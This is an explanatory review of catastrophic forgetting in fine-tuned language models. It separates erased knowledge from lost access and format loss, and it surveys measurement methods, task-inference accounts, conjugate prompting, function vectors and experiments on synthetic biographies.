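# Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning: Lost Knowledge versus Lost Access and Format

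## Fine-tuning, forgetting and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network is trained on something new. In language models it mostly follows fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, a general model fine-tuned on a firm's customer emails might write better emails but do worse at arithmetic. "Forgetting" covers any such drop, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training may have overwritten what the model had learned, in which case only new training can restore it. Or the weights may still hold the knowledge, but the model answers in the wrong form or treats the question as a different task, in which case a better prompt may be enough.

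Test scores rarely show whether a model has lost knowledge or only the ability to access it or answer in the required format. In an early and often cited experiment, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BLOOMZ, a family of open multilingual models, on five writing tasks in sequence: simplifying a text, replying in an emotional conversation, writing questions, writing explanations, and writing headlines that contain a given word. During this sequence, they tested the models on MMLU, a large benchmark of four-option exam questions. On the social-science part, the score of the 7.1-billion-parameter version fell from 36.18% to 26.06%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. The model could have lost its knowledge of social science, or it could have lost the ability to pick one lettered option out of four, which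 none of the writing tasks had exercised.

Another of their results tends to support the second interpretation. The steepest losses were in reading comprehension, where the same model dropped from 48.79% to 33.05%. Those tests include the passage with the answer in the prompt, so the model needs very few stored facts to do well, and missing facts are a poor explanation for the drop. This evidence is only suggestive, because models also have to learn how to read a passage, and training can overwrite that skill too.

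Luo and colleagues also reported that larger models forgot more. As the paper suggests, this is mostly because larger models started with higher scores, while every size finished close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Averaged over all of MMLU, the 1.1-billion-parameter model fell from 27.19% to 23.84% and the 7.1-billion-parameter model from 33.08% to 25.61%.

### How a language model learns

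A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its weights, billions of numbers in the models discussed here, fix those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting it, position by position, so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

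L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually appeared. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the sum much more.

Supervised fine-tuning uses this same loss but trains the model on example answers written by people or another model. When the examples cover many kinds of request, this is called instruction tuning, and it turns a base model (one with pretraining only) into an "instruct" model that does what a user asks. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and the update makes answers with high rewards more probable. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

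None of these procedures has a mechanism to protect old abilities. Each update changes the weights slightly, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, to lower the loss on the current batch of examples. The model also uses these weights for everything it learned before. If the batch contains only headlines, getting worse at chemistry doesn't raise the loss, so nothing in the update prevents it. One remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new. Another is to penalise drift from the original model, which requires a measure of drift.

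The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model completes a sentence with "Paris" at probability 0.9 and "Lyon" at 0.1, and the tuned model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.23 if p is the original model and 0.31 if p is the tuned one. The order matters because p supplies the weights in the sum. With the original model as p, the penalty is largest when the tuned model has stopped producing outputs that the original would have produced. With the tuned model as p, it is largest when the tuned model produces new outputs that the original would almost never have produced. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly includes a KL penalty of this sort.

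The cross-entropy of q measured against p equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which measures the uncertainty in p and does not depend on q. Fine-tuning does not change the original model, so when p is that model's predictions, minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence.

### Low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix:

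W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d₂ rows and d₁ columns. B has d₂ rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d₁ columns. The constant α scales their product BA, which is added to W₀. The rank r is usually small. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain r·d₁ + r·d₂ numbers. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than 1%. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original before training.

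The product BA can shift a layer's output along at most r directions, though the low rank doesn't limit how far the weights move along them. The limit on directions makes it plausible that LoRA disturbs less of what the model already does, as many people assume, but a large move along a direction that many old abilities share could do plenty of harm. The scaling factor also complicates comparisons. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, replaced the usual α/r with 1/√r, arguing that the usual factor slows learning at high ranks. An experiment that raises the rank under the usual α/r formula therefore changes the scaling as well as the rank.

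### An old problem from small networks

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, decades before today's language models, and called it "catastrophic interference". They taught a small network the addition facts that involve the number one, then those that involve two, and found that the second round of training wrecked what the network had learned in the first. Roger Ratcliff reported similar failures in 1990 in network models of recognition memory. Both papers came out of psychology. Children who learn to add two do not lose the ability to add one, so a network that does is a doubtful model of human memory. Those early networks began with almost no prior training. Later studies, reviewed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026), found that pretrained networks resist forgetting better than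 networks trained from scratch, and the old name now also covers much milder cases.

### Erasure, loss of access and format loss

Forgetting is called erasure when the weights no longer hold the information, and loss of access when the weights still hold it but the model's ordinary outputs no longer use it. Format loss is a loss of access in which the model answers in the wrong form or performs the wrong task.

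A model that used to name Canberra as the capital of Australia might, after fine-tuning on headlines, respond to the same question with a headline about Australian politics. This is format loss if the model still produces "Canberra" when given a few solved examples that show the expected kind of answer. It is also format loss if the model writes "Canberra" where the grading program expects the letter B. A model with a wider loss of access might interpret the question correctly and reply in the right form but say "Sydney", even though rewording the question, reading the model's internal activations or some other method still recovers "Canberra". After erasure, no method recovers the answer unless someone supplies the fact again.

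In 1966, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone made much the same distinction between lost knowledge and lost access. They had people learn lists of words that belonged to categories, then asked some to recall the words freely and gave others the category names as cues. The people with cues recalled more, so the words the others missed must often have still been in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. A language model's prompt acts as a cue. But a cue can also help someone guess. For example, a person who hears "four-footed animal" may say "horse" without remembering any horse on the list. For models as well as people, a better score after a better cue therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a memory was recovered.

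The definitions concern what a model's weights store, but nearly every test measures the model's output. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. Stronger tests exist, such as probing a model's activations or retraining it briefly to see how fast an ability returns, but they have problems too. Fine-tuning could also both weaken a stored fact and make it harder to reach. *CapTrack* (2026), a suite of tests for post-trained models, instead separates latent competence, default behaviours and compliance with a required protocol.

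### What the common measures miss

Most studies report accuracy on old tasks before and after training. This is easy to measure and shows whether the model still does the job, which is what users care about. However, gains and losses cancel out in the total. Kalajdzievski tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on general instructions and tested it on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave a different answer from the original on 32.8% of the questions. Some of those changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so the share that went from right to wrong is smaller. Average scores have the same limitation when they are used to measure repair. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) bring tuned models back to 93.4% of the original models' average score on a set of general benchmarks, but that average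 doesn't show whether the repaired models get the same questions right as the originals did.

Accuracy also has a floor, as the BLOOMZ results show, and it depends on a grader finding the answer in the model's output.

A second measure is the cross-entropy loss on old text, such as encyclopedia articles. It requires no questions, answer format or grader, and it detects shifts too small to change the model's top answer. But it averages over all tokens, and few tokens carry facts. If one token in 200 depends on a particular piece of knowledge and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the average loss rises by only 0.02. A slight change in the probabilities the tuned model assigns to different styles, spread over every token, can cause the same rise even though nothing of value is lost. The loss is also a poor measure of forgetting on text that the original model already predicted badly, since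 there was little to forget.

Divergence from the original model's outputs avoids that last problem because it compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's, not with the true answers. Kalajdzievski uses a cross-entropy version of it. In the Paris example above, both models would still answer "Paris", so accuracy would stay the same, but the divergence would show the change. However, divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes from improvements. It rises when fine-tuning corrects an error or updates the name of a president, just as it does when the model loses a fact.

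The remaining option is to count, question by question, how many correct answers the model lost and how many it gained. Harmon and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, by training its general Qwen2.5 model further on code. By Harmon and colleagues' count, the model lost correct answers on 7.6% of the questions and gained them on 6.2%. Comparing averages would have shown only a drop of between one and two points.

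### Counting lost answers, and correcting for luck

Counting brings in a new difficulty. On a four-option test a model will get some questions right by luck, and on a second attempt the luck will fall elsewhere. Each such switch looks like a forgotten answer. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the switches that luck alone would produce. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, the wrong answers make up (k − 1)/k of its guesses, so the lucky guesses come to x = (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. The share it truly knows is what remains:

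a − x = (ka − 1)/(k − 1)

The formula converts BLOOMZ's social science scores of 36.18% and 26.06% to about 14.9% and 1.4%. The ten-point drop means the model lost about nine tenths of its accuracy above chance.

For the count of lost answers, call F the share of questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. The expected contribution of luck is the share of lucky guesses before, times the error rate after, and the corrected figure is

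F_true = max(F − x_before · (1 − a_after), 0)

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and the model gains no new answers, F is 10%. Lucky guesses before training made up 6.7% of the questions, and subtracting 30% of that, or 2%, from F leaves 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this case, but its formula yields 8%.) The same amount is subtracted from the gains. Forgetting cannot exceed the share of questions the model truly knew before training.

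The correction for guessing is probably too small. If a model scores 70% on a four-option test, goes through training that changes nothing, and retakes the test with fresh guesses, 7.5% of all questions will switch from right to wrong. This is because 10% of its answers were lucky guesses, and each has a three in four chance of being wrong the second time. The formula subtracts only 3%, because it uses the error rate over the whole test instead of the error rate on guessed questions. The remaining 4.5% looks like forgetting, although the model forgot nothing. Real models vary less than this, since a model that does not know an answer often makes the same guess twice. INTELLECT-2, whose training seems to have barely altered the model it started from, shows a loss of just 1.3%. Still, a measured loss of 3% or 4% is weak evidence that a model lost any knowledge.

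As a separate check, Harmon and colleagues tested each model with at least three random seeds and recounted using only questions on which two runs agreed. The recount correlated strongly with the corrected figures across benchmarks, so the ranking of models looks more reliable than the exact levels.

They applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair compared before and after a stage of training, on benchmarks with about 100 subdivisions. The table gives some of the totals as percentages of all questions, after the correction for luck.

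| Training | Model | Lost | Gained | Known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 58.6 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 6.0 | 10.0 | 72.3 |
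| Reasoning training on a small dataset | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 | 74.3 |
| Reasoning training on much code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Reasoning training on much mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting below 10% low and above 20% high. By that scale, most ordinary recipes cause modest forgetting, and with several, the model gains more correct answers than it loses. BLOOMZ's near-total loss may be due to training on five narrow writing tasks in a row with no general data in between, which is not how developers usually train models for release. Luo and colleagues found some evidence for this. Training on their five tasks lowered the score of Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta, from 34.72% to 26.8% on the humanities part of MMLU, but mixing in 10,000 general instructions kept the score at 30%.

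The breadth of the data seems to matter in the larger study too. Reasoning models trained on mathematics or code alone lost more than models trained on a mixture, and small datasets did little harm of any kind. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning caused about equal losses. That last comparison deserves less weight than the others because the finished models also differ in their starting point, data and amount of training, so a controlled experiment could easily give a different result.

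Averaging the weights of the old and new models, a popular remedy, did not reliably help. It failed badly where training had changed the weights a lot, as in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, where the overall norm of the change was 87% of that of the original weights. It slightly improved OpenThinker 7B, where the change was 1.8%.

Some of the paper's categories are narrower than their names suggest. The paper reports spikes of forgetting in "Culture" and "Knowledge", and Llama 3.1 8B loses 25.3% in Culture after instruction tuning. But the Culture group consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and the Knowledge group includes a test of counting objects. These results are not enough to conclude that instruction tuning removes cultural knowledge in general.

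Even a corrected count of lost answers measures only a model's outputs. When Harmon and colleagues first tested models that had been further pretrained on code or mathematics, they used a plain chat prompt, and the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. This was in large part because the coding models wrapped their answers in code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might start to reply and then continue into a program, with the answer somewhere inside. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt removed most of this apparent forgetting, and the paper's main results for base models use prompts of that kind. The paper gives instruct models no examples, so every comparison between a base model and its instruct version changes both the weights and the prompt.

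The grading program also produced false losses. The Nemotron models also placed answers inside Python code, and some coding models answered with a number when the test required the letter beside it. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B lost 21.4% of the questions out of the 50.1% it had known, and the researchers found replies that ignored the instructions and sometimes ran into random multilingual text. They then had a separate language model read the replies and pick out the answers. The overall trends stayed the same, but this model's unusually large losses shrank.

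Harmon and colleagues accept that their corrected figure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has, and that the same doubt applies to the gains. A base model that fails a mathematics question but answers it correctly after instruction tuning may have been able to solve it all along.

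## Lost output formats and misread tasks

A fine-tuned model can keep an old skill but apply a different one. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether one sentence followed from another, a task it had learned earlier. It answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label it had since learned to assign to Yahoo questions. The answer makes sense for sorting questions by topic, so the model seems to have mistaken one task for the other.

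*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, proposes a general explanation for such errors. Many prompts don't name their task, so the model has to infer it from the wording. They argue that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data, even when the model still has the old skills.

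### A model as a mixture over tasks

Their account treats the model's answer as an average over the tasks that the prompt might be asking for:

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and t is a task. The last term is the skill itself, meaning how the model would answer if it were certain of the task. The other term is the inferred task, which by Bayes' rule depends on two things:

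p(t | x) ∝ p(t) · p(x | t)

The prior p(t) is the probability the model assigns to task t before it processes the prompt, and p(x | t) is how well prompt x fits that task. Fine-tuning on a single task raises that task's prior because every training example belongs to it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model knows one old task and one new task, and fine-tuning raises the prior probability of the new task from 0.5 to 0.95. If a prompt fits the old task four times as well as the new one, the odds before fine-tuning are 4 to 1 for the old task, a probability of 0.80. After fine-tuning, the prior odds for the old task are 1 to 19, so the same prompt gives odds of 4 to 19, a probability of 0.17. The model now usually performs the wrong task, although its skill at the old one has not changed. A clearer prompt that fits the old task 100 times as well as the new one raises the probability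 to 0.84.

Solved examples in the prompt can provide this extra evidence. If each example independently favours the old task by 4 to 1, two examples leave its probability at 0.46, but three raise it to 0.77. If fine-tuning has changed only the prior, enough examples should restore the old skill.

### The regression experiment and conjugate prompting

Kotha and colleagues tested the account on small transformers that learned linear regression. Each prompt listed inputs with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for one more input. A hidden vector of weights linked inputs to outputs. In some prompts this vector came from a short fixed list, and in others it was a new draw from a Gaussian distribution.

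The two kinds of prompt call for different methods. For a vector from the list, the best method is to check which listed vectors fit the examples. For a new vector, it is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to noisy data. A model that has to handle both kinds does best by blending the two predictions:

ŷ = g · ŷ_list + (1 − g) · ŷ_ridge

The weight g is the probability, given the examples, that the vector came from the list. Kotha and colleagues pretrained the models on both list and continuous prompts, then fine-tuned them on list prompts only. The models got better at list prompts and worse at continuous ones. This could mean that they had lost the ability to do ridge regression, or that g had become too high.

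To find out which, the researchers introduced conjugate prompting. It changes a prompt so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but still needs the same skill, then reverses the change in the answer. For regression, they multiplied all the outputs in the prompt by a constant and divided the model's prediction by the same constant. The scaled examples no longer fit any vector on the list, but ridge regression works on them as well as before. This recovered part of the lost performance, so at least part of the skill had survived.

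For language models, Kotha and colleagues translated prompts into other languages, because most fine-tuning data is in English. One test concerned in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The prompts could be read either as a pattern to continue or as an instruction to follow, and instruction tuning had made models more likely to follow the instruction. Translation restored some of the in-context learning, as well as some of the natural-language reasoning that models had lost in further training on code. Translated prompts also got models to produce harmful content, which is relevant to how fine-tuning affects refusals.

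### Changing the inferred task inside the model

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the inferred task in the model's activations. A function vector is a set of activations that represents a task, such as giving a word's antonym. To find one, they gave the model solved examples with the answers shuffled, so it usually failed. They then replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with that head's average output on correct examples. If this made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task. They added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get the function vector.

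They then fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks and tested the effect of adding or subtracting these vectors. Adding the original model's vector for an old task improved scores on that task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, the average gain was 7.3 points in one sequence. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of five layers, and the vector brings in information about the old task from outside the tuned model. Subtracting the newly learned task's vector gives better evidence of surviving knowledge because it adds no information about the old task. In one case this raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1, so the knowledge behind those extra points must still have been in the tuned model.

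Another of their results fits less well with a change in the prior alone. After a sequence of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 57.9 to 47.4 on HellaSwag with no examples in the prompt. With five examples, it fell from 59.0 to 24.2, about the score expected from guessing among four endings. Examples of the old task should have helped the model identify it, but they made its answers worse. In all twelve combinations of model and training sequence in the paper's main comparison, average performance fell further with examples than without them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had also changed how the models interpreted examples, so that they inferred the new task from examples of the old one. In the formula, this is a change in p(x | t), and more examples of the same kind may not fix it.

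*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) gives a more extreme, theoretical case. It studies regression in a simplified one-layer transformer whose optimal weights can be calculated exactly. The pretrained model learns from examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning then trains it to do one regression task without examples. If fine-tuning can change every attention weight and reaches its optimum, the model does the task perfectly without examples. But when the prompt does contain examples, even infinitely many, its error is as high as if it always predicted zero. The training loss didn't reward using examples, so the optimum doesn't preserve that ability.

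The result is different when fine-tuning can change only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on but not which tokens it attends to. With d input variables, the fraction of avoidable error that remains is 2/(d + 4) without examples and 1/(d + 4)² with unlimited examples. For 20 variables, that is 8.3% and 0.17%. The model learns most of the new task and keeps almost all of its ability to learn from examples. These exact figures don't apply to real models, which have many layers and whose fine-tuning usually stops well short of the optimum. But the theory shows that fine-tuning can remove in-context learning in a way that no number of examples would restore.

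### Format specialisation

A fine-tuned model can also answer nearly every prompt in the wrong format. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) call this format specialisation in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model from Google, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. Then they gave it trivia questions, each with one solved example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its replies were "True" or "False". On translation prompts, the share was above 99% after 500 steps.

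After fine-tuning, scores fell on six of the eight tests. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 17.58% to 0.15%, and scores on two translation and two summarisation tests fell to zero. The two tests whose scores did not fall used the same answer format as the fine-tuning task, and accuracy on one of them rose from 46% to 73%.

Wang and colleagues also showed that the model learns the format before the task. They shuffled the training labels so that the answers were still "True" or "False" but had no link to the sentences, which left only the format to learn. At the first step, the weight changes from the shuffled and the correct data pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity near 1). After 400 steps the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and by then nearly every answer was in the new format.

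Their remedy was to store the format outside the model. They first trained a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They then froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it attached. They removed it for other tasks. The model scored 92.78% on the fine-tuning task, slightly above the 92.06% from ordinary fine-tuning, and kept a TriviaQA score of 17.64%. When they trained the soft prompt and the model at the same time, its TriviaQA score fell to 0.75%.

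So a model can learn this task without losing its ability to answer trivia questions. The ordinarily tuned model may still have lost some of that knowledge, but its answers don't show whether it did, because it replied "True" or "False" to nearly everything. Finding out would require getting that same model to answer in the right form.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), who work for a company that fine-tunes models to reason in Greek, ran a similar test in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. Scores on commonsense questions fell by 3.0 points, with a drop in all 12 fine-tuned versions they compared, so it looked like real forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a format that restricted the possible answers, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The gain may be noise, since changing only the random seed moved one configuration's average score by 7.7 points.

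Many of the tuned models reasoned normally but left out the final answer line needed for grading. The released tuned version of Qwen3.6 omitted it on about a quarter of the Greek questions. Its mathematics score was 83.3%, against 92.9% for the original model. When only replies with the line were counted, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. On commonsense questions, the same restriction narrowed the gap only from 6.6 points to 4.0. It may also overstate the tuned model's ability, because the model might omit the line more often on questions that are hard for it.

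### When a prompt supplies the answer

A special prompt can raise a score without drawing on an old ability, because it may contain part of the answer or turn a hard question into an easy one. Experiments by Sun and colleagues show how difficult this is to rule out. They use "pseudo forgetting" to describe cases where instructions no longer activate a skill the model still has, which is close to Zheng and colleagues' "spurious forgetting". In their first test, Sun and colleagues wrote the beginning of a correct explanation and let the tuned model finish it. On two sentence-comparison tasks, Llama 2 13B needed 40% of the explanation to regain its old accuracy, and the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. By their own check, openings longer than 20% contain information about the answer. The larger models partly recovered at 20%, which is better evidence that some of the skill remained.

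In their second test, they added a string of meaningless tokens to the instruction, which restored the correct answer on more than 90% of the sampled questions that the model had forgotten. However, an automated search used the correct answer to find each string. It chose a separate string for each question to raise the probability of that answer or of the start of a correct explanation. When a task has only two or three possible labels, a search like this might be able to make the model output any of them. Running the same search towards a wrong label would show how much of the 90% is due to the search.

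Several controls can help to answer the objection:

- **Give the original model the same new prompt.** If its score rises as much as the tuned model's, the prompt has probably made the task easier.
- **Give the prompt to a model that never had the skill.** If that model also succeeds, the prompt is supplying the answer or teaching the task.
- **Choose one prompt in advance and test it on new questions.** A fixed prompt cannot contain the answer to each of them.
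- **Shuffle the answers in the solved examples.** These still show the expected format but no longer show how to get the right answer. If they restore as much accuracy as correct examples do, the tuned model only needed to see the format.

Conjugate prompting does well by these criteria. Translation follows a fixed rule that doesn't use the answer, and models trained mostly on English usually perform worse in other languages. The rescaled regression prompts pose the same mathematical problem as the originals.

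### Early loss of access and later loss of knowledge

After a little fine-tuning, a model may only be misreading the task, but it may still lose the knowledge later. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues looked for the point at which this happens. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, for ten epochs (complete passes through the data). After each epoch, they tried to restore the model's familiarity with ordinary text by training a copy for one epoch on web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that resembles the original pretraining data. They used about 40,000 passages, which together had as many tokens as the instruction data. They picked passages that a Llama model already predicted well, so that the copy would learn few new facts.

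The restoration worked for style. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen on other web pages during fine-tuning and returned to about its original level. In the early epochs, scores on MMLU and ARC also returned to the original model's level or slightly above it. Zhang and colleagues call this stage pseudo forgetting. Later, the restored copies scored below the original even though their perplexity had recovered, and the researchers call this actual forgetting. It began after about four epochs for the 7-billion-parameter model and two for the 13-billion-parameter one.

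The order of the two stages is plausible, but the exact turning points are less certain. The smaller model's MMLU scores all lay within about six points of each other, and both tests were multiple choice. The web pages could also have retaught some facts. A score that one epoch of web text fails to restore might still recover with more training on such text, so the later stage does not prove that the knowledge was erased.

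A more controlled experiment supports the same order and suggests a cause. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar where each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of these rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but their activations still represented the dropped expansions as equivalent to the ones they kept using. The models could also still predict correctly from text that used the dropped rules. They lost this knowledge only after orders of magnitude more training.

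The two losses also depend differently on the learning rate η. When every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the distance it moves after t steps is proportional to ηt, so the number of steps needed to move a given distance is proportional to 1/η. When the updates are random noise, they partly cancel, so the distance is proportional to η√t and the number of steps is proportional to 1/η². In the experiment, the loss of behaviour followed the first rule and the loss of understanding followed the second. With a third of the learning rate, the model would take three times as long to drop the old behaviour but nine times as long to lose the understanding behind it. This suggests that the model drops the behaviour because the new data consistently pushes it to, while the understanding is lost through accumulated noise.

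Luo, Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in a model that they pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after step 100. If French text returned to the training data before that deterioration began, the model recovered its French at once. If it returned later, the model relearned much more slowly. They suggest that models which recover under a different prompt are in the stage where output has changed but representations have not yet begun to deteriorate. Their main experiments only narrowed what the model had already learned, so fine-tuning that teaches new material could follow a different course.

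### Changes beyond factual knowledge

Many changes after fine-tuning involve neither facts nor a misread task. *CapTrack* measured such changes in seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 80 billion parameters, after further training on legal or medical data. Legal training lowered one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's performance across languages by 16.4%, even though the model gained 0.4% on a difficult knowledge test and 0.7% on a test of following instructions.

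The study compared instruction tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Instruction tuning lowered the measures by 12.66% on average, while DPO lowered them by 2.4% to 2.7%, including in a run designed to rule out differences in the training data. These are percentages of each model's starting score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. The table shows some of the changes after instruction tuning on legal data.

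| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of relevant points in answers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The largest changes are in style, and some users would welcome shorter answers with fewer lists. The overall average combines style measures with accuracy, so it does not mean that the models lost an eighth of their abilities. Other changes are clearly harmful. For example, Llama models became 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns.

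Applying DPO after instruction tuning reduced the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7% and raised their coverage of relevant points to 4.8% above the original level. This suggests that instruction tuning had changed how the models responded more than what they could do, although DPO is also training and could have retaught some of the lost abilities. An earlier paper, *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024), also found that tuning harms instruction following more than world knowledge. Sun and colleagues object that it tested the two with different prompt formats, which could itself produce such a gap.

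*CapTrack* found the largest losses in multilingual performance, which fell by up to 29.4% in Llama models after instruction tuning. This result is harder to reconcile with conjugate prompting. If fine-tuning on English mainly biases how a model reads English prompts, performance in other languages should fall less. Translation may still help when an English prompt triggers the wrong task, but a tuned model can also be worse at working in the other language.

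## Spurious forgetting: the synthetic biography experiments

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, looked for surviving knowledge by retraining a model instead of improving the prompt. They taught a small transformer facts about invented people, then trained it on facts about other people until it stopped answering correctly about the first group. Finally, they retrained it on some of the old facts to see whether the others came back.

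Spurious forgetting is a drop in performance caused by a loss of task alignment rather than a loss of knowledge. Task alignment here means the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given kind of prompt, and is unrelated to alignment with human values. The formal definition has two conditions: new training sharply raises the model's loss on an old task, and further training on data that shares no facts with that task can return the loss to its original level. One successful recovery is therefore enough to show that the model kept the knowledge, but a failed recovery is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was lost, because other retraining data might have worked.

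### Why invented people make a clean test

Real facts are hard to use for this, because the retraining data might contain them or make them easy to guess. Zheng and colleagues' dataset describes 200,000 invented people, each with a unique name, a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. A program drew all of these except the employer's city at random from lists, such as 300 universities and 263 companies, so a model can't infer one person's university from another's. Everyone at a company has the same employer city, but the model still has to know where a person works to name it.

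The model started with random weights and went through three stages. In pretraining, it learned short biographies of 100,000 people. In Task 0, it learned to answer questions about these people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" It already had the facts, so it only had to learn to use them in answers. Task 1 consisted of the same questions about 20,000 new people. The model had never trained on their biographies, so it had to learn their details from the questions and answers.

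### The collapse and the recovery

In the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. By then the model had trained on only 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions, which seems far too few to erase details about so many people.

To check, the researchers took copies of the model from many points in training, trained each copy for one epoch on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and was still 96% for copies from the end of Task 1. The two halves share no facts, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers, and the weights must still have held them.

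Format loss probably did not cause this, because the two tasks use the same questions with different names, so Task 1 introduced no new format. The model seems to have still processed the question correctly but lost the ability to retrieve the old answer. Palit and colleagues later traced a similar collapse to a shared shift in the representations of all the old facts.

One weakness is that Zheng and colleagues scored the drop and the recovery differently. For the drop, they averaged the probability the model gave to the first token of the right answer. For the recovery, they counted fully correct answers. The first score can be much lower than the second, because a model can give the right token a probability of only 0.3 and still choose it. First-token scores also reward guessing. For example, 115 of the 300 universities begin with "University of". But the different scores do not explain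 the result. In the paper's later comparison of remedies, where the default score is the share of fully correct answers, the same training leaves Task 0 accuracy at 11%. The gap at the end of Task 1 is therefore between 11% and 96% on the same score.

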